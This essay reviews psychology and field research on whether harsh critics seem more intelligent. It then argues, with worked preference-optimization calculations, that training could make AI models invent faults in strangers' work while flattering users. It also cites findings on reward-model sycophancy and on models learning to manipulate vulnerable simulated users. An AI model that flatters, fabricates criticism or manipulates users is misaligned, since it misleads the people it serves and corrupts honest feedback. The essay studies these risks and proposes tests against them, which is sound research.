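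One plausible explanation is that readers rate critics lower for criticism they didn't expect and higher for criticism that looks difficult. Amabile's reviews would then have contained little unexpected criticism and a lot that looked difficult, and the blender reviews the reverse. Nobody seems to have tested this, though it would not be hard. Researchers could give people reviews of books and blenders, with and without reasons, and ask about the reviewers' intelligence, expertise and honesty separately.

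For now, the two papers shouldn't carry equal weight for every claim. The claim that anyone who says something negative looks intelligent is probably false, because Kim and Goodman tested it on far more people and products than Amabile did. Only Amabile's small set of reviews supports the narrower claim that reasoned criticism makes a professional critic look intelligent, but these product studies don't refute it.

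The two reviews of the bus essay are more like Amabile's material, since they give reasons and the student presumably wanted to hear about problems. But the rater may also have read the essay, in which case his own opinion of it is probably the expectation that matters. If he thinks the section on cost is good, a reviewer who attacks it will look wrong rather than clever. An invented fault would be most likely to impress him if it were in a part of the essay that he hadn't read closely or couldn't judge.

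### Immoral people seem less competent

The compensation effect, by which coldness can make someone seem more competent, doesn't seem to extend to people who behave badly. *Unethical and Inept?* (Stellar and Willer, 2018) reports six studies in which 1,567 participants judged people who had, for example, cheated on a laboratory task, acted selfishly in an economic game or received low morality ratings from their co-workers. Participants thought these people less competent than others. This result went against what the paper calls the "evil genius" hypothesis, that people without scruples might seem better at getting what they want.

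People don't seem to know that they judge this way. In a pilot study with 98 adults, 82% said private wrongdoing was irrelevant to competence at work in all three cases they considered (a waiter who had shoplifted, an engineer who neglected an elderly parent and a doctor who cheated on his wife). If raters understand their view of harsh reviewers just as poorly, asking them why they preferred one review to another won't reveal much.

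Stellar and Willer trace the effect to social intelligence, the ability to understand other people and handle social situations. Participants thought immoral people lacked it, and this explained their low competence ratings more reliably than general intelligence or self-control did. The effect disappeared when the researchers described an immoral person as highly socially intelligent.

A harsh review isn't an offence like shoplifting, though gratuitous cruelty comes closer. Yet the students in Amabile's study found the negative reviewer more cruel and still thought that reviewer smarter. Both findings could be right if readers think someone can be good at analysing books but hopeless with people. How much this matters would then depend on how much tact the job needs. A newspaper critic needs very little, but someone who gives feedback to a student needs a lot.

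### Criticism of one's own work

The participants in all these experiments were onlookers. People who receive criticism have their self-esteem to protect, and one way to do that is to think badly of the critic. Sinclair and Kunda (2000) examined students' evaluations of their professors shortly after the students had learned their grades. According to *Gender Bias in Student Evaluations of Teaching*, by Hoorens, Dekkers and Deschrijver, students gave lower evaluations to professors who had given them bad grades, and the drop was larger for women. Students with good grades evaluated men and women about equally. Hoorens and colleagues also found a bias against the female professor among Belgian students who imagined getting a bad grade, unless the students had first done an exercise that bolstered their self-image. These studies involved grades rather than reviews, and the students were evaluating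 teaching rather than intelligence. An earlier paper by Sinclair and Kunda, *Reactions to a Black Professional*, is more direct on both points. Participants criticized by a Black evaluator rated him as relatively incompetent, while detached observers showed no such effect. Both of Sinclair and Kunda's papers concern prejudice as much as criticism, so they can't show how much recipients would mark down a critic they held no stereotype about. But they make it doubtful that a student who pastes her own essay into a chatbot will take a harsh answer as a sign of intelligence, even if a hired rater would.

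## Field data and surveys on how critics are received

Kim and Goodman's participants had no reason to care about the blender, but people who read reviews on Amazon are usually thinking of buying something. Amazon has long asked these readers whether each review was helpful. Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil, Kossinets and colleagues (2009), in *How Opinions are Received by Online Communities*, used the answers to test what they called the "brilliant-but-cruel hypothesis", after Amabile's paper. They collected over four million reviews of about 675,000 books from Amazon's American site and analysed the million or so that had at least ten helpfulness votes.

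### Helpfulness votes on Amazon

A review's helpfulness ratio is the share of voters who found it helpful, so 26 helpful votes out of 32 give a ratio of 0.81. The signed difference is the review's star rating minus the book's average rating. A three-star review of a book that averages four stars has a signed difference of −1.

The median helpfulness ratio was highest for reviews that matched the average rating, and it fell further for reviews below the average than for those above it. This contradicts two predictions. If voters admired harsh critics, a review one star below the average would have a higher ratio than a review one star above it. If voters simply favoured whatever most people think, which the paper calls the conformity hypothesis, the two reviews would have equally low ratios.

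Amazon's helpfulness votes are a poor test of Amabile's finding because voters weren't asked whether a reviewer was intelligent. A shopper could think a hostile reviewer brilliant and still vote "no" because the review didn't help her choose a book. But the preference labels used to train AI models also record an overall verdict, not who seemed smarter. Any credit critics get for intelligence therefore matters for training only if it is large enough to affect that verdict, and on Amazon it apparently wasn't.

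Amazon's votes are only partly comparable to preference labels. Amazon's voters chose whether to vote and judged one review at a time with its star rating visible, while paid raters usually have to choose between two answers that have no star ratings.

### Why slightly negative reviews did worse

The pattern depended on how much a book's reviewers disagreed. When they nearly all gave the same rating, voters preferred reviews that matched the average. When they disagreed somewhat, reviews slightly above the average did best. For the most disputed books, with a rating variance of 3 or more (the maximum on a five-star scale is 4), reviews on either side of the average did better than reviews that matched it, and those above it did best.

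Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil and colleagues show that a simple model of individual bias can produce all of this. Each voter has a personal opinion of the book and finds a review helpful if its rating is close to that opinion. A share p of the voters are well disposed toward the book, and the rest are not. If μ is the average opinion and α is the distance between the two groups, then

centre of the favourable group = μ + (1 − p)α

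centre of the unfavourable group = μ − pα

The helpfulness of a review with rating x is then roughly proportional to the number of voters whose opinion is near x:

h(x) = p·f(x) + (1 − p)·g(x)

where f and g describe how opinions are spread within each group.

Suppose a book averages three stars and 60% of voters view it favourably. If the two groups of voters are one star apart, their centres are at 3.4 and 2.4. They overlap so much that h has a single peak, which is a little above three stars because the favourable group is larger. If the groups are three stars apart, their centres are at 4.2 and 1.2, and hardly any voters agree with a three-star review, as long as opinions within each group are similar.

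In this model, the slightly negative review does worse because an unhappy minority has pulled the average below what most voters think, so a reviewer who goes even lower moves further from the majority. Voters in the model neither dislike nor admire harshness itself. The paper claims only that this model fits the data, not that it is the only one that would. Voters could still give critical reviewers a small bonus for seeming clever, as long as agreement matters more.

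The researchers repeated the analysis on Amazon's British, German and Japanese sites and found the same general pattern, with one exception. For highly disputed books in Japan, reviews with below-average star ratings were voted more helpful than those with above-average ratings. Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil and colleagues describe this as an aspect of the brilliant-but-cruel hypothesis, but that seems to overstate the result. Their own model can explain it if most of the voters on those books disliked them and voted for critics they agreed with. The Japanese data were also less clean, because the researchers couldn't remove the duplicates that Amazon creates when it shows one review under several editions of a book.

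### Reviews that people had copied

Reviewers whose ratings are far from the average may just write worse reviews. To check this, Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil and colleagues used the fact that people on Amazon often copy reviews from one product to another. They found 8,313 pairs of reviews in which at least 70% of the sentences were nearly identical. In one pair, a review complained that a product for learning Chinese through songs would give the buyer a migraine, and the same complaint appeared under the Korean version with little more than the language changed. The first review was rated helpful by 26 of 30 voters, and the second by 7 of 11.

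Across the pairs, the copy whose rating was closer to its product's average generally had the higher helpfulness ratio. When one copy was as far above its product's average as the other was below, any significant difference in helpfulness favoured the one above. Poor writing therefore can't fully explain the differences in helpfulness.

But the same words can be a good review of one product and a bad review of another. If the songs in the Korean version were better, voters who had tried it were right to mark the complaint down. A complaint that doesn't fit a product is also likely to come with a rating far from the product's average. Comparing copied reviews controls for how well they are written but not for whether they are right, which should matter more to a rater of AI feedback.

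Other research on helpfulness votes has found advantages for negative reviews, though these seem to depend on factors other than negativity. Korfiatis analysed 7,659 book reviews from Amazon's British site and found that a bias toward negative reviews disappeared after controlling for readability, length and similar signs of quality. According to Yin, Mitra and Zhang, readers find a review more helpful when it confirms what they already believe, and the strength of this effect depends on how confident they are. Positive reviews therefore have the advantage when a product's average rating is high, and negative reviews when it is low.

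Kim and Goodman's account of expectations seemed to predict this reversal, in which negative reviews have the advantage when a product is badly rated, but their experiments didn't find it. The reversal also suggests that raters could favour criticism without being impressed by critics. Someone who has read forty weak student essays may expect the next one to be weak, and will probably find a harsh review of it more convincing than a kind one.

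### How researchers rated peer reviews

Scientists who judge peer reviews do something much closer to a rater's job than shoppers do. In *Peer Reviews of Peer Reviews*, Goldberg, Stelmakh and colleagues (2023) asked people involved in NeurIPS 2022, a leading machine learning conference, to rate the reviews of papers submitted there. The 7,740 volunteers included the papers' authors, other reviewers of the same papers, the meta-reviewers who oversaw them, and outside experts who had not handled the papers. With both the paper and the review available, they rated each review's overall quality from 1 to 7. They also rated how well it showed an understanding of the paper, covered the required aspects, supported its claims and gave constructive feedback.

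Authors preferred favourable reviews by a wide margin. To separate this from real differences in quality, the researchers compared pairs of reviews in which one recommended accepting a paper and the other recommended rejecting it. Each pair had been rated by the same author, the longer review was at most one and a half times the length of the shorter, and the average scores from people other than the authors were within a point of each other. Across these 418 pairs, authors rated the favourable review 1.41 points higher on average. They rated it higher 82% of the time, counting ties as half. A Bradley–Terry reward model trained on these comparisons would have scored the favourable reviews about 1.5 points above the unfavourable ones.

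The authors had nothing to gain from this, since their ratings had no effect on their papers or on the reviewers. They also rated the favourable reviews as better supported (by 1.28 points on a five-point scale) and more constructive (by 1.15). Recipients evidently reward praise even when asked how well a review supports its claims.

The negative-evaluator effect is about onlookers. Among the other reviewers, meta-reviewers and outside experts, Goldberg and colleagues found no strong trend between how favourable a review was and how highly people rated it. Reasoned criticism should look the most impressive, according to Amabile's explanation, but these expert readers, who had the work in front of them, didn't rate it noticeably higher.

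This comes from a plot of average scores, though, with no controls for length or anything else. If the harsh reviews at NeurIPS were on average a bit worse than the kind ones, perhaps because some reviewers had only skimmed the paper, a flat line could hide a bonus for harshness. If they were better, it could hide a penalty. An older study, mentioned by Goldberg and colleagues, gives some reason to expect good reviews to contain more criticism. Researchers sent reviewers a fictitious manuscript with known flaws, then asked journal editors to rate the reviews. The editors appropriately gave somewhat higher ratings to reviews that reported more of the flaws.

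The NeurIPS study also included a randomized trial, though it varied the length of reviews and not their harshness. The researchers padded ten reviews with useless text, for example by repeating the summary in other sections or pasting in the paper's abstract. This raised the average length from 268 words to 755. They randomly assigned 458 of the outside experts to rate either an original or a padded version. The padded reviews averaged 4.29 and the originals 3.73, a difference of 0.56 points (rounded down to "nearly 0.5" in the study's abstract). The largest gain, 0.83 points, was on whether the review covered all the required aspects.

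If repeating the abstract makes a review seem more thorough, then a list of invented faults probably would too. A reviewer who wants to fill a page about a good essay can list minor or imaginary problems more easily than keep praising it. Raters might then reward invented criticism because it is long, even if they have no preference for criticism. Researchers who compared harsh and kind reviews without controlling for length would confuse a preference for long reviews with a preference for critical ones.

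Individual ratings were also noisy. When two evaluators rated the same two reviews and neither gave a tie, they disagreed about which was better 28% to 32% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. With this much disagreement, a small preference for critics would be hard to detect in a few hundred comparisons, but a reward model trained on hundreds of thousands could still learn it.

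### Beliefs about cynics

Surveys also show a somewhat different form of the idea that negative people are clever. In *The cynical genius illusion*, Stavrova and Ehlebracht (2019) studied beliefs about cynics, whom they define as people who think that self-interest lies behind all human actions. Someone can be a cynic in this sense without being a harsh critic, or the reverse. For example, a person who believes that most people would cheat if they could may still love every book they read. The research therefore bears on the negative-evaluator effect only by analogy.

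In most of the studies, participants read about a cynical person and a less cynical one and assigned each of them tasks. Some tasks were cognitive, such as solving a mathematical problem, and others were social, such as cheering up a lovesick teenager. In the last study, participants could instead choose a mixture of the two people for each task. These were the results, with an even split at 50%:

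| Participants | Cynic's share of cognitive tasks | Effect size (d) | Cynic's share of social tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 195 American online workers | 70% | 0.76 | 6% |
| 190 American online workers | 56% | 0.20 | No social tasks |
| 137 German students | 62% | 0.48 | 13% |
| 152 British adults (mixture) | 56% | 0.46 | 22% |

The belief appeared in all four studies, and in the first it was just as common among participants who weren't cynical themselves. The size of the effect varied a lot. It was smallest in the only study without social tasks, which also replaced the word "idealistic", which hints at naivety, with "positive". It is hard to say which change mattered more. When a study includes social tasks, nearly everyone assigns them to the nicer person, and some participants may then give the mathematics to the cynic to even things out. This would resemble the compensation effect, in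 which people who judge one person to be warmer judge the other to be more competent.

Participants were also most confident in the cynic's mathematical ability and least confident in his verbal skills. The analogy would be most useful for essay reviewing, but that task is mostly verbal, so the analogy is weakest there.

Stavrova and Ehlebracht then used existing surveys in three further studies to check whether cynics really are more able. The largest survey covered about 200,000 people in 30 countries.

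- Among 9,197 German adults, cynicism had a correlation of −0.25 with an index of cognitive tests.
- Among 879 young Germans, those who had scored higher on a test of cognitive ability at 16 to 18 were less cynical one to seven years later (−0.17).
- Across the 30 countries, the average correlation was −0.16 for both literacy and numeracy.

Cynics did slightly worse on the tests, although a correlation of −0.16 explains less than 3% of the variation between people. The relationship was weaker in more corrupt countries, because able people there were more cynical. It nearly vanished in Russia, which had the weakest rule of law in the sample. Stavrova and Ehlebracht infer that able people adjust their cynicism to their surroundings. Good judges could easily do the same with criticism, being harsh about bad work and generous about good work. If so, a rater who rewards harshness regardless of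 the quality of the work would not be rewarding good judgment.

### Respect without a job offer

A rater may also think someone is clever but prefer somebody else. *Cynical, But Useful?* (Spiridonova, Stavrova and colleagues, 2023) reports three preregistered studies about a manager called Jamie, described as either cynical or trusting. In the first, 244 employees in Britain expected the cynical Jamie to be better at preventing lying, theft and other misconduct (4.67 against 3.87 on a seven-point scale) but far worse at encouraging loyalty and initiative (2.80 against 4.96).

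In the second study, 252 employees imagined hiring a manager. They again thought the cynical Jamie would be better at preventing misconduct, but they were much less willing to hire that candidate (2.23, against 3.74 for the trusting Jamie), offered less money, and expected worse performance. In the third study, some of the 395 participants were told that the department had a lot of misconduct. This narrowed the gap in willingness to hire from 2.28 points to 0.66, but participants still favored the trusting Jamie.

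This is some of the most useful evidence on the AI hypothesis outside the study of reviews, because it bears on whether perceived competence outweighs low liking. People granted the cynic a real advantage in one skill and still preferred the other candidate, though the preference depended on the job. A rater told to pick the review that catches the most errors is in a position more like that of the department with the thieves, and might be more forgiving of a harsh reviewer than a rater asked which review is better overall.

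### Criticizing to say something new

Wanting to look intelligent is one motive for criticism. *Differentiation drives the erosion of positivity on social media* (Mao, Leong and colleagues, 2026) proposes another, which is that people want to say something different from what others have said, and complaints give them more ways to do it. In the Harvard Gazette's *Does vitriol make you feel special?*, Joshua Jackson, a Harvard psychologist and coauthor of the paper, gave the example of a film discussion, where once somebody has written that they liked the film, there isn't much to add except what was wrong with it.

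Erman's *Why Online Conversations Devolve Into Hostility* reports an analysis of 2.05 billion comments from 2,150 communities on the discussion site Reddit. Comments grew more negative as threads got longer and as communities got older. Negativity within threads rose by only about 1%, and 62% of communities became more negative over the years while 38% became more positive. Controlling for how far each comment departed in meaning from the original post reduced the trend within threads by 28% and removed the trend across a community's history.

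So the wish to be different, at least as the researchers measured it, does not explain most of the trend within threads. The measure is a little ambiguous, since an angry comment may differ from the original post because its author has changed the subject.

An experiment with 3,685 participants is better evidence of cause. Five successive groups added comments to a simulated feed, and the researchers rewarded some participants for being unique and others for conforming. Nobody asked participants to be negative, but comments became more negative when the reward was for being unique, and only then. The effect was stronger when the feed had started out positive. The drift may not continue forever. Jackson told the Harvard Gazette that in the rare threads with thousands of comments, people can eventually stand out by being positive again.

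None of this shows that readers thought the negative commenters were more intelligent. If anything, it makes the other evidence harder to interpret. Gibson's students wrote harsh film reviews to appear smart, but they may have been harsh only because that was the easiest way to avoid saying something obvious.

Kim and DellaPosta's study of beer reviews is similarly ambiguous. It used 1.66 million reviews from BeerAdvocate, and according to Rice Business, reviewers were more likely to contradict the majority when a beer already had many reviews and high ratings. This tendency was stronger for beers considered lowbrow. Kim and DellaPosta attribute it to reviewers who want to seem skilful without losing their legitimacy. It could also arise because enthusiasts try a new beer first and ordinary drinkers, who like it less, try it after it becomes famous.

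### Cause and selection

Field data are difficult to interpret because people choose what to review, what to read and whether to vote, as the beer example shows. Kuan and Hui (2015) treat attracting votes and being helpful as separate outcomes for this reason. Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil and colleagues kept only reviews with at least ten votes, about a quarter of the total. This would exclude a harsh review that most shoppers scrolled past, and the votes would not capture the opinions of shoppers who thought a reviewer clever but didn't vote.

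Large samples give a very precise estimate of how voters reacted to the reviews they voted on, but they don't establish whether the verdict caused the reaction. Field data still make it unlikely that harsh critics have a large advantage with every audience, since a million book reviews show the opposite and thousands of researchers rated harsh and kind peer reviews about equally. All of this evidence is consistent with a smaller advantage, or with one that exists only among readers who can't judge the work themselves.

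Randomized field tests are possible, and they have already complicated the related belief that negative language attracts readers. *Rethinking the Negativity Bias Online* covers more than 150,000 randomized tests of headlines on 398 news platforms and finds no average effect of negative language. The effect differed sharply between platforms, and five further experiments suggest that it depends on what readers are trying to do. Clicking on a headline has little to do with admiring its writer, but the differences between platforms show that an average from one website would have been a bad guide to another.

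Nobody seems to have run an equivalent test on reviewers. The padding trial at NeurIPS comes close and could be adapted with a small change. Researchers could keep each review's length and specific observations the same, randomly make its conclusion favourable or unfavourable, and ask experts who hadn't written the paper to rate both the review and the reviewer's ability. They could then see whether a harsh verdict makes a reviewer look more intelligent and, separately, whether it makes the experts prefer the review.

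## How a rater's perception would become a trained behaviour

A preference for criticism that is too small to detect in the NeurIPS ratings would have little effect at a conference, but it would matter more in AI training because the standard methods amplify raters' preferences.

### From choices to rewards

The Bradley–Terry formula turns a gap between two rewards into the probability of a choice, but it also works backwards. If raters choose output A over output B with probability p, the best-fitting rewards satisfy

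r(A) − r(B) = ln(p / (1 − p))

where ln is the natural logarithm and p / (1 − p) is the odds that A wins.

Suppose two reviews of the bus essay are equally good, except that one adds the unfounded complaint about extra drivers that a footnote already accounts for. If onlookers choose the version with the complaint 55% of the time (an invented number, like the others in this example), the reward gap is ln(0.55 / 0.45), or about 0.20.

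A 55% rate of choosing the critical review could mean that every rater leans slightly toward criticism, or that one rater in ten always picks the critical review and the other nine choose at random. The reward gap is the same in both cases.

### From rewards to behaviour

The next step is to find a model whose outputs score well but which hasn't moved too far from its starting point. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, write this goal as

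maximize: average of r(x, y) − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

- x is the prompt and y is an output.
- π_ref(y | x) is the probability that the starting model answers x with y, and π(y | x) is the same probability for the model in training.
- r(x, y) is the reward for that output, averaged over what the model in training writes.
- KL(π ‖ π_ref), the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the average of ln(π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)) over the same outputs. It is zero if the two models are identical and grows as they diverge.
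- β is the price of divergence. A smaller β lets training go further in pursuit of reward.

*EXACT* (2026), a paper on personalizing language models, derives the solution step by step. At the best possible model, moving a little probability from one output to another can't improve the total. This requires

r(x, y) − β ln(π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)) = the same constant for every output y

If this quantity were higher for one output than for another, shifting probability toward the first would help. Solving for π, and requiring the probabilities to add up to 1, gives

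π*(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y) / β) / Z(x)

Here π* is the optimal model, exp(z) means e to the power z, and Z(x) is the sum of π_ref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y) / β) over all possible outputs. So each output keeps its starting probability, multiplied by a factor that grows exponentially with its reward. Direct preference optimization aims for the same optimum. (Anyone comparing this with the work of Shapira and colleagues should note that their β is the inverse of this one.)

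Z(x) is the same for every answer to a prompt, so it cancels out when two answers are compared. Training multiplies the odds of A over B by exp((r(A) − r(B)) / β). Since only the difference in reward matters, a reward model that scored every review of an essay equally low would discourage none of them.

### A 55% preference after training

Suppose the starting model puts an unfounded criticism in 10% of its reviews, which is odds of 1 to 9, and β is 0.1. A reward gap of 0.20, which corresponds to raters being almost evenly divided, multiplies the odds by exp(0.20 / 0.1), or about 7.4. The new odds are 7.4 to 9, so the share of reviews containing an unfounded criticism rises from 10% to about 45%.

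The result depends heavily on β. The rate would reach only 12% at a β of 1, but 86% at 0.05. Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, put the usual range at 0.01 to 0.1, so the example uses the top of that range, where the effect is smallest. They calculate that at 0.1, an output that 80% of people prefer to its only rival would appear 99.9999% of the time. With no penalty for divergence, according to *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026), the optimal model always gives the highest-scoring output, so every review in the example would contain the complaint about the drivers.

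The result also depends on the starting rate. If only 1% of reviews had contained an unfounded criticism, training would have raised the rate to 7%, and if none had, it would have stayed at zero. A model could therefore first learn the behaviour from harsh reviews in its pre-training text, and raters' preferences would then amplify it.

A developer might also repeat the process, starting from the trained model. If raters still chose criticism 55% of the time, a second round would multiply the odds by 7.4 again and raise the rate to 86%. *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent* (2026) calls repeated preference training a plausible way for a trait to keep growing, though users may stop preferring a trait once it becomes extreme. Amplification was rare in the paper's own experiments, which trained models on synthetic documents rather than on preferences.

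The calculation mainly shows that even a weak preference can matter. Its percentages aren't forecasts, because the formula describes a perfect optimum. Shapira and colleagues point out that real reward models learn from limited comparisons and that real training only approximates the best solution.

### Traits that travel with reward

Two papers from 2026 generalize this argument to any trait of a model's outputs. Shapira and colleagues prove that training makes a trait more common exactly when, among the starting model's outputs, it has a positive covariance with the factor exp(r / β). Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, reach a similar result from the Price equation, which biologists use to describe how a trait changes from one generation to the next:

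ΔT = Cov(ω, s) + E(ω · Δs)

Here s is how much of the trait an output has, T is the average of s, and ω is the output's probability after an update divided by its probability before. The last term covers changes in how much of the trait a given output has. It is zero for a trait of the text itself, because a harsh review remains harsh whichever version of the model wrote it. In the worked example, training multiplies the probability of each review with the complaint by about 4.5 and the probability of each review without it by about 0.6. The covariance is 0.35, which equals the rise in the share of reviews with the complaint from 10% to 45%.

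Shapira and colleagues tested their account on sycophancy. For questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer, they generated 64 replies that agreed and 64 that corrected the user, and scored them with public reward models. On roughly 30–40% of the questions, agreement had the higher average reward. They then had a model write several answers to each question and kept the one with the highest reward. As the number of answers grew, sycophancy rose on the questions where agreement had the higher reward and fell on the others. The mathematics is not specific to agreement, so the same test would work for criticism.

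An experiment by Soubki and colleagues suggests a different route to manufactured criticism. They trained a small language model on multiple-choice arithmetic questions that came with a hint, such as "Another person suggested D", and rewarded only correct answers. Depending on the run, the hints were right 10%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 90% of the time. The researchers then tested the models on 512 questions with wrong hints. Models whose training hints had been right at least half the time followed almost every wrong hint, while the others ignored them. Following the hints had been a good way to get answers right during training, even though the reward never favoured agreement itself.

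A model that learned to review by practising on mostly weak essays could acquire the same habit of finding fault, even if every rater was fair and none thought critics were clever.

The best-studied precedent is length. According to *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (2026), a paper on stylistic habits in research writing, raters prefer longer responses, training makes responses longer, and much of the measured gain from preference training comes from length alone. This bias has been hard to remove. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) examined five high-quality reward models and still found biases related to length, sycophancy and overconfidence. They do not list a bias toward criticism.

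### Mixing onlookers and recipients

The students who wrote the essays would probably be less keen on unfounded criticism. Suppose that, as recipients, they choose the version with the complaint only 35% of the time. A developer who pools their choices with the onlookers' gets a win rate of

0.55w + 0.35(1 − w)

where w is the onlookers' share of the labels. This exceeds one half only if w is greater than 0.75, so onlookers must supply more than three quarters of the labels before the pooled preference favours criticism.

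| Onlookers' share of labels | Critical version wins | Reward gap | Reviews with unfounded criticism after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 35% | −0.62 | 0.02% |
| 50% | 45% | −0.20 | 1.5% |
| 75% | 50% | 0 | 10% |
| 90% | 53% | 0.12 | 27% |
| 100% | 55% | 0.20 | 45% |

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, explain why the pooled win rate decides the outcome. They use "hidden context" for anything that affects raters' choices but isn't in the reward model's input, such as who the rater is. They prove that when there is hidden context, Bradley–Terry training ranks outputs by their Borda count, which is the average probability that raters prefer an output to the alternatives. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) notes that this result is exact only with unlimited comparisons and a fully flexible reward model. A Borda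 count doesn't reflect the strength of raters' preferences, so a student who is upset by a false accusation has the same single vote as an onlooker who barely has a preference.

### The user's work and other people's

Pooling assumes that the reward model can't distinguish the two situations, but it often can, because its input includes the prompt and people tend to mention whose work they are asking about. If the reward model learns separate preferences for "my essay" and "an essay I found", a single model can match both the top and bottom rows of the table. It would invent faults in 45% of other people's essays and in about one in 4,400 of the user's own. A developer who tested it only on users' own essays would conclude that it doesn't invent faults.

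The same model would probably flatter its users as well. If recipients choose a version with unearned praise 65% of the time, training at a β of 0.1 multiplies the odds of such praise by about 490, which raises a 10% rate to 98%. The recipients' preference is three times as far from an even split as the onlookers' 55%, but its effect on the odds is about 65 times as large. So if the two preferences compete, as they would if the prompts contained no information about who wrote the essay, flattery has a large advantage. The evidence for flattery is also much stronger, since researchers have measured the reward for agreement in many reward models.

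User feedback could produce both habits without hired raters, because the same person may ask about her own essay one day and a stranger's the next.

Shapira and colleagues conjecture that sycophancy will be worse when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the answers, partly because people who hold a mistaken belief prefer answers that confirm it. They didn't test this in their paper. The hypothesis implies that manufactured criticism will instead be worse when someone else rates the answers. Researchers could test both predictions by training two models on the same prompts, one with the writers' ratings and one with other people's.

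Some evidence suggests that models can learn to treat people differently in this way. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams and Carroll, 2024) reports that models trained on feedback from simulated users learned to identify and manipulate the vulnerable ones, even when these were only 2% of users, while behaving appropriately with the rest. Distinguishing "my essay" from "her essay" should be easier than identifying vulnerable users.

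Models already respond to a similar cue. *When Truth Is Overridden* (2025) compared prompts that state an opinion in the user's first person with prompts that attribute it to someone else, such as a professor of computer science. *Claim Framing as a Driver of LLM Sycophancy* (2026) reports that the first-person prompts in that comparison produced more sycophancy. The comparison concerns opinions rather than essays, and it doesn't show that raters caused the difference.

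To test the prediction about essays, researchers could give a model an essay whose strengths and faults they know, sometimes adding "I wrote this" and sometimes "A stranger wrote this". If the hypothesis is right, the model will make false complaints about the stranger's essay, and more of them than it made before preference training. More criticism of the stranger's essay than of the user's wouldn't be enough to support the hypothesis, because flattery alone would make the model too gentle with the user. The other writer should be a stranger rather than a rival, since the model might attack a rival's essay to please the user.

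### Where the argument could fail

For the hypothesis to hold, a rater's impression of the author's intelligence has to influence the rater's verdict on the text. *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (2023) hypothesizes that complex language could lead a rater to think the author is intelligent and knowledgeable, and therefore that the content is true. Criticism could have the same effect, at least on a rater who doesn't know the subject well enough to judge the content.

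A rater's dislike of a critical reviewer could also cancel out the credit for intelligence. Training responds to the net effect and is sensitive to small changes in it. If perceived competence adds 0.3 to the reward of a critical review and lower liking subtracts 0.1, the net gain is 0.2, as in the worked example. If lower liking subtracts 0.4 instead, training reduces the rate of unfounded criticism from 10% to about 4%. *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) reports that the responses people choose are slightly more positive in tone than those they reject, though sentiment and politeness have limited influence on their own. A model might also avoid the trade-off by inventing a flaw and describing it kindly. Such a review could get credit for intelligence without seeming cold, and training would favour it over both a harsh review and an honest one.

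Raters who check the essay may notice that a criticism is false, which should count heavily against the review. But checking protects the model only from the false criticisms that raters catch. Suppose raters catch one unfounded criticism in ten and choose the version containing it only 10% of the time, while versions containing the other nine still win 55% of the time. Unfounded criticism then wins 50.5% of comparisons. If the reward model can't distinguish obvious inventions from plausible ones, training raises the overall rate of unfounded criticism only from 10% to 12%. If it can, training nearly eliminates the obvious ones but makes the plausible ones much more common, and the overall rate rises to 43%.

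In that second case, the average reward for unfounded criticism is slightly lower than the reward for leaving it out. Shapira and colleagues warn that an average gap predicts the direction of change when optimization is weak, but that a group of high-scoring outputs can outweigh it when optimization is strong. To reduce sycophancy, they propose subtracting a penalty from the reward whenever the model endorses a false belief. A similar penalty of 0.20 for unfounded criticism would keep its rate in the worked example at 10%, but the developer would need a reliable way to detect such criticism, which raters could also use if it existed.

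People may also judge AI critics differently from human ones. In *AI, Expert or Peer?* (2025), trainee teachers rated feedback from a language model as fairer and more useful when they thought a person had written it. General distrust of AI shouldn't affect preference data much, because it applies to both outputs being compared and cancels out. Distrust would matter more if it made people give AI less credit for criticism in particular.

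Raters may expect an AI model to be agreeable, which could make its criticism either less or more convincing. Kim and Goodman's account of expectancy violation suggests that unexpected criticism will make the model seem less credible. But a rater who expects flattery has little reason to believe praise. Suppose he thinks that a model praises 95% of good essays and 80% of bad ones, and that half of all essays are good. Praise should raise his estimate of the probability that an essay is good from 50% to only 54%, whereas criticism should lower it to 20%. A model with a reputation for flattery might therefore be especially convincing when it makes up a fault.

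Each step could be tested separately, and most of the tests wouldn't require training a model.

| Step | Would support it | Would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Seeming intelligent improves the rating | Critical reviews win more often among raters who also think their author more intelligent | Raters think the critic more intelligent but choose the critical review no more than half the time |
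| Competence outweighs liking | Critical reviews win even among raters who like them less | Critical reviews win only after a rewrite makes them warmer |
| Raters miss invented faults | The preference remains when raters have the essay and time to check it | The preference disappears or reverses when they see the relevant passage |
| AI critics get the same credit as human ones | The preference is equally strong whether raters think a person or a model wrote the reviews | It appears only when raters think a person wrote them |
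| The reward model learns valence | It gives a higher score to a review with an invented fault than to the same review without it | It gives a higher score only when the fault is real |
| One model learns both habits | After training, it invents more faults in strangers' work and fewer in the user's | It flatters users but reviews strangers' work accurately |

The reward model is probably the easiest to test, because it can score thousands of reviews without new raters. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025), a study of biases in preference models, rewrites a response to add a feature such as jargon or vagueness, then rewrites it again to remove that feature. Comparing the two rewrites should be fairer than comparing the first with the original, since any side effects of rewriting would be present in both. Researchers could add and remove unfounded criticism in the same way.

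Tests with people need large samples. To have an 80% chance of distinguishing a true preference of 55% from an even split, a test needs about 780 comparisons, not counting ties. *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026) found a median tie rate of 21% between closely matched models in Chatbot Arena. At that rate, the test would need about 1,000 comparisons in total.

Training on ties could also be part of a solution. *Selective Tie Learning* (Moya, Matlia and colleagues, 2026) reports that adding pairs of equally preferred responses to the training data can make a model rely less on irrelevant features. A developer could include pairs of equally good reviews, one favourable and one critical, and label each pair a tie. The developer would have to assign the label, because a rater who thinks the critical review is cleverer won't call the pair a tie.

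## Studies of people rating AI outputs

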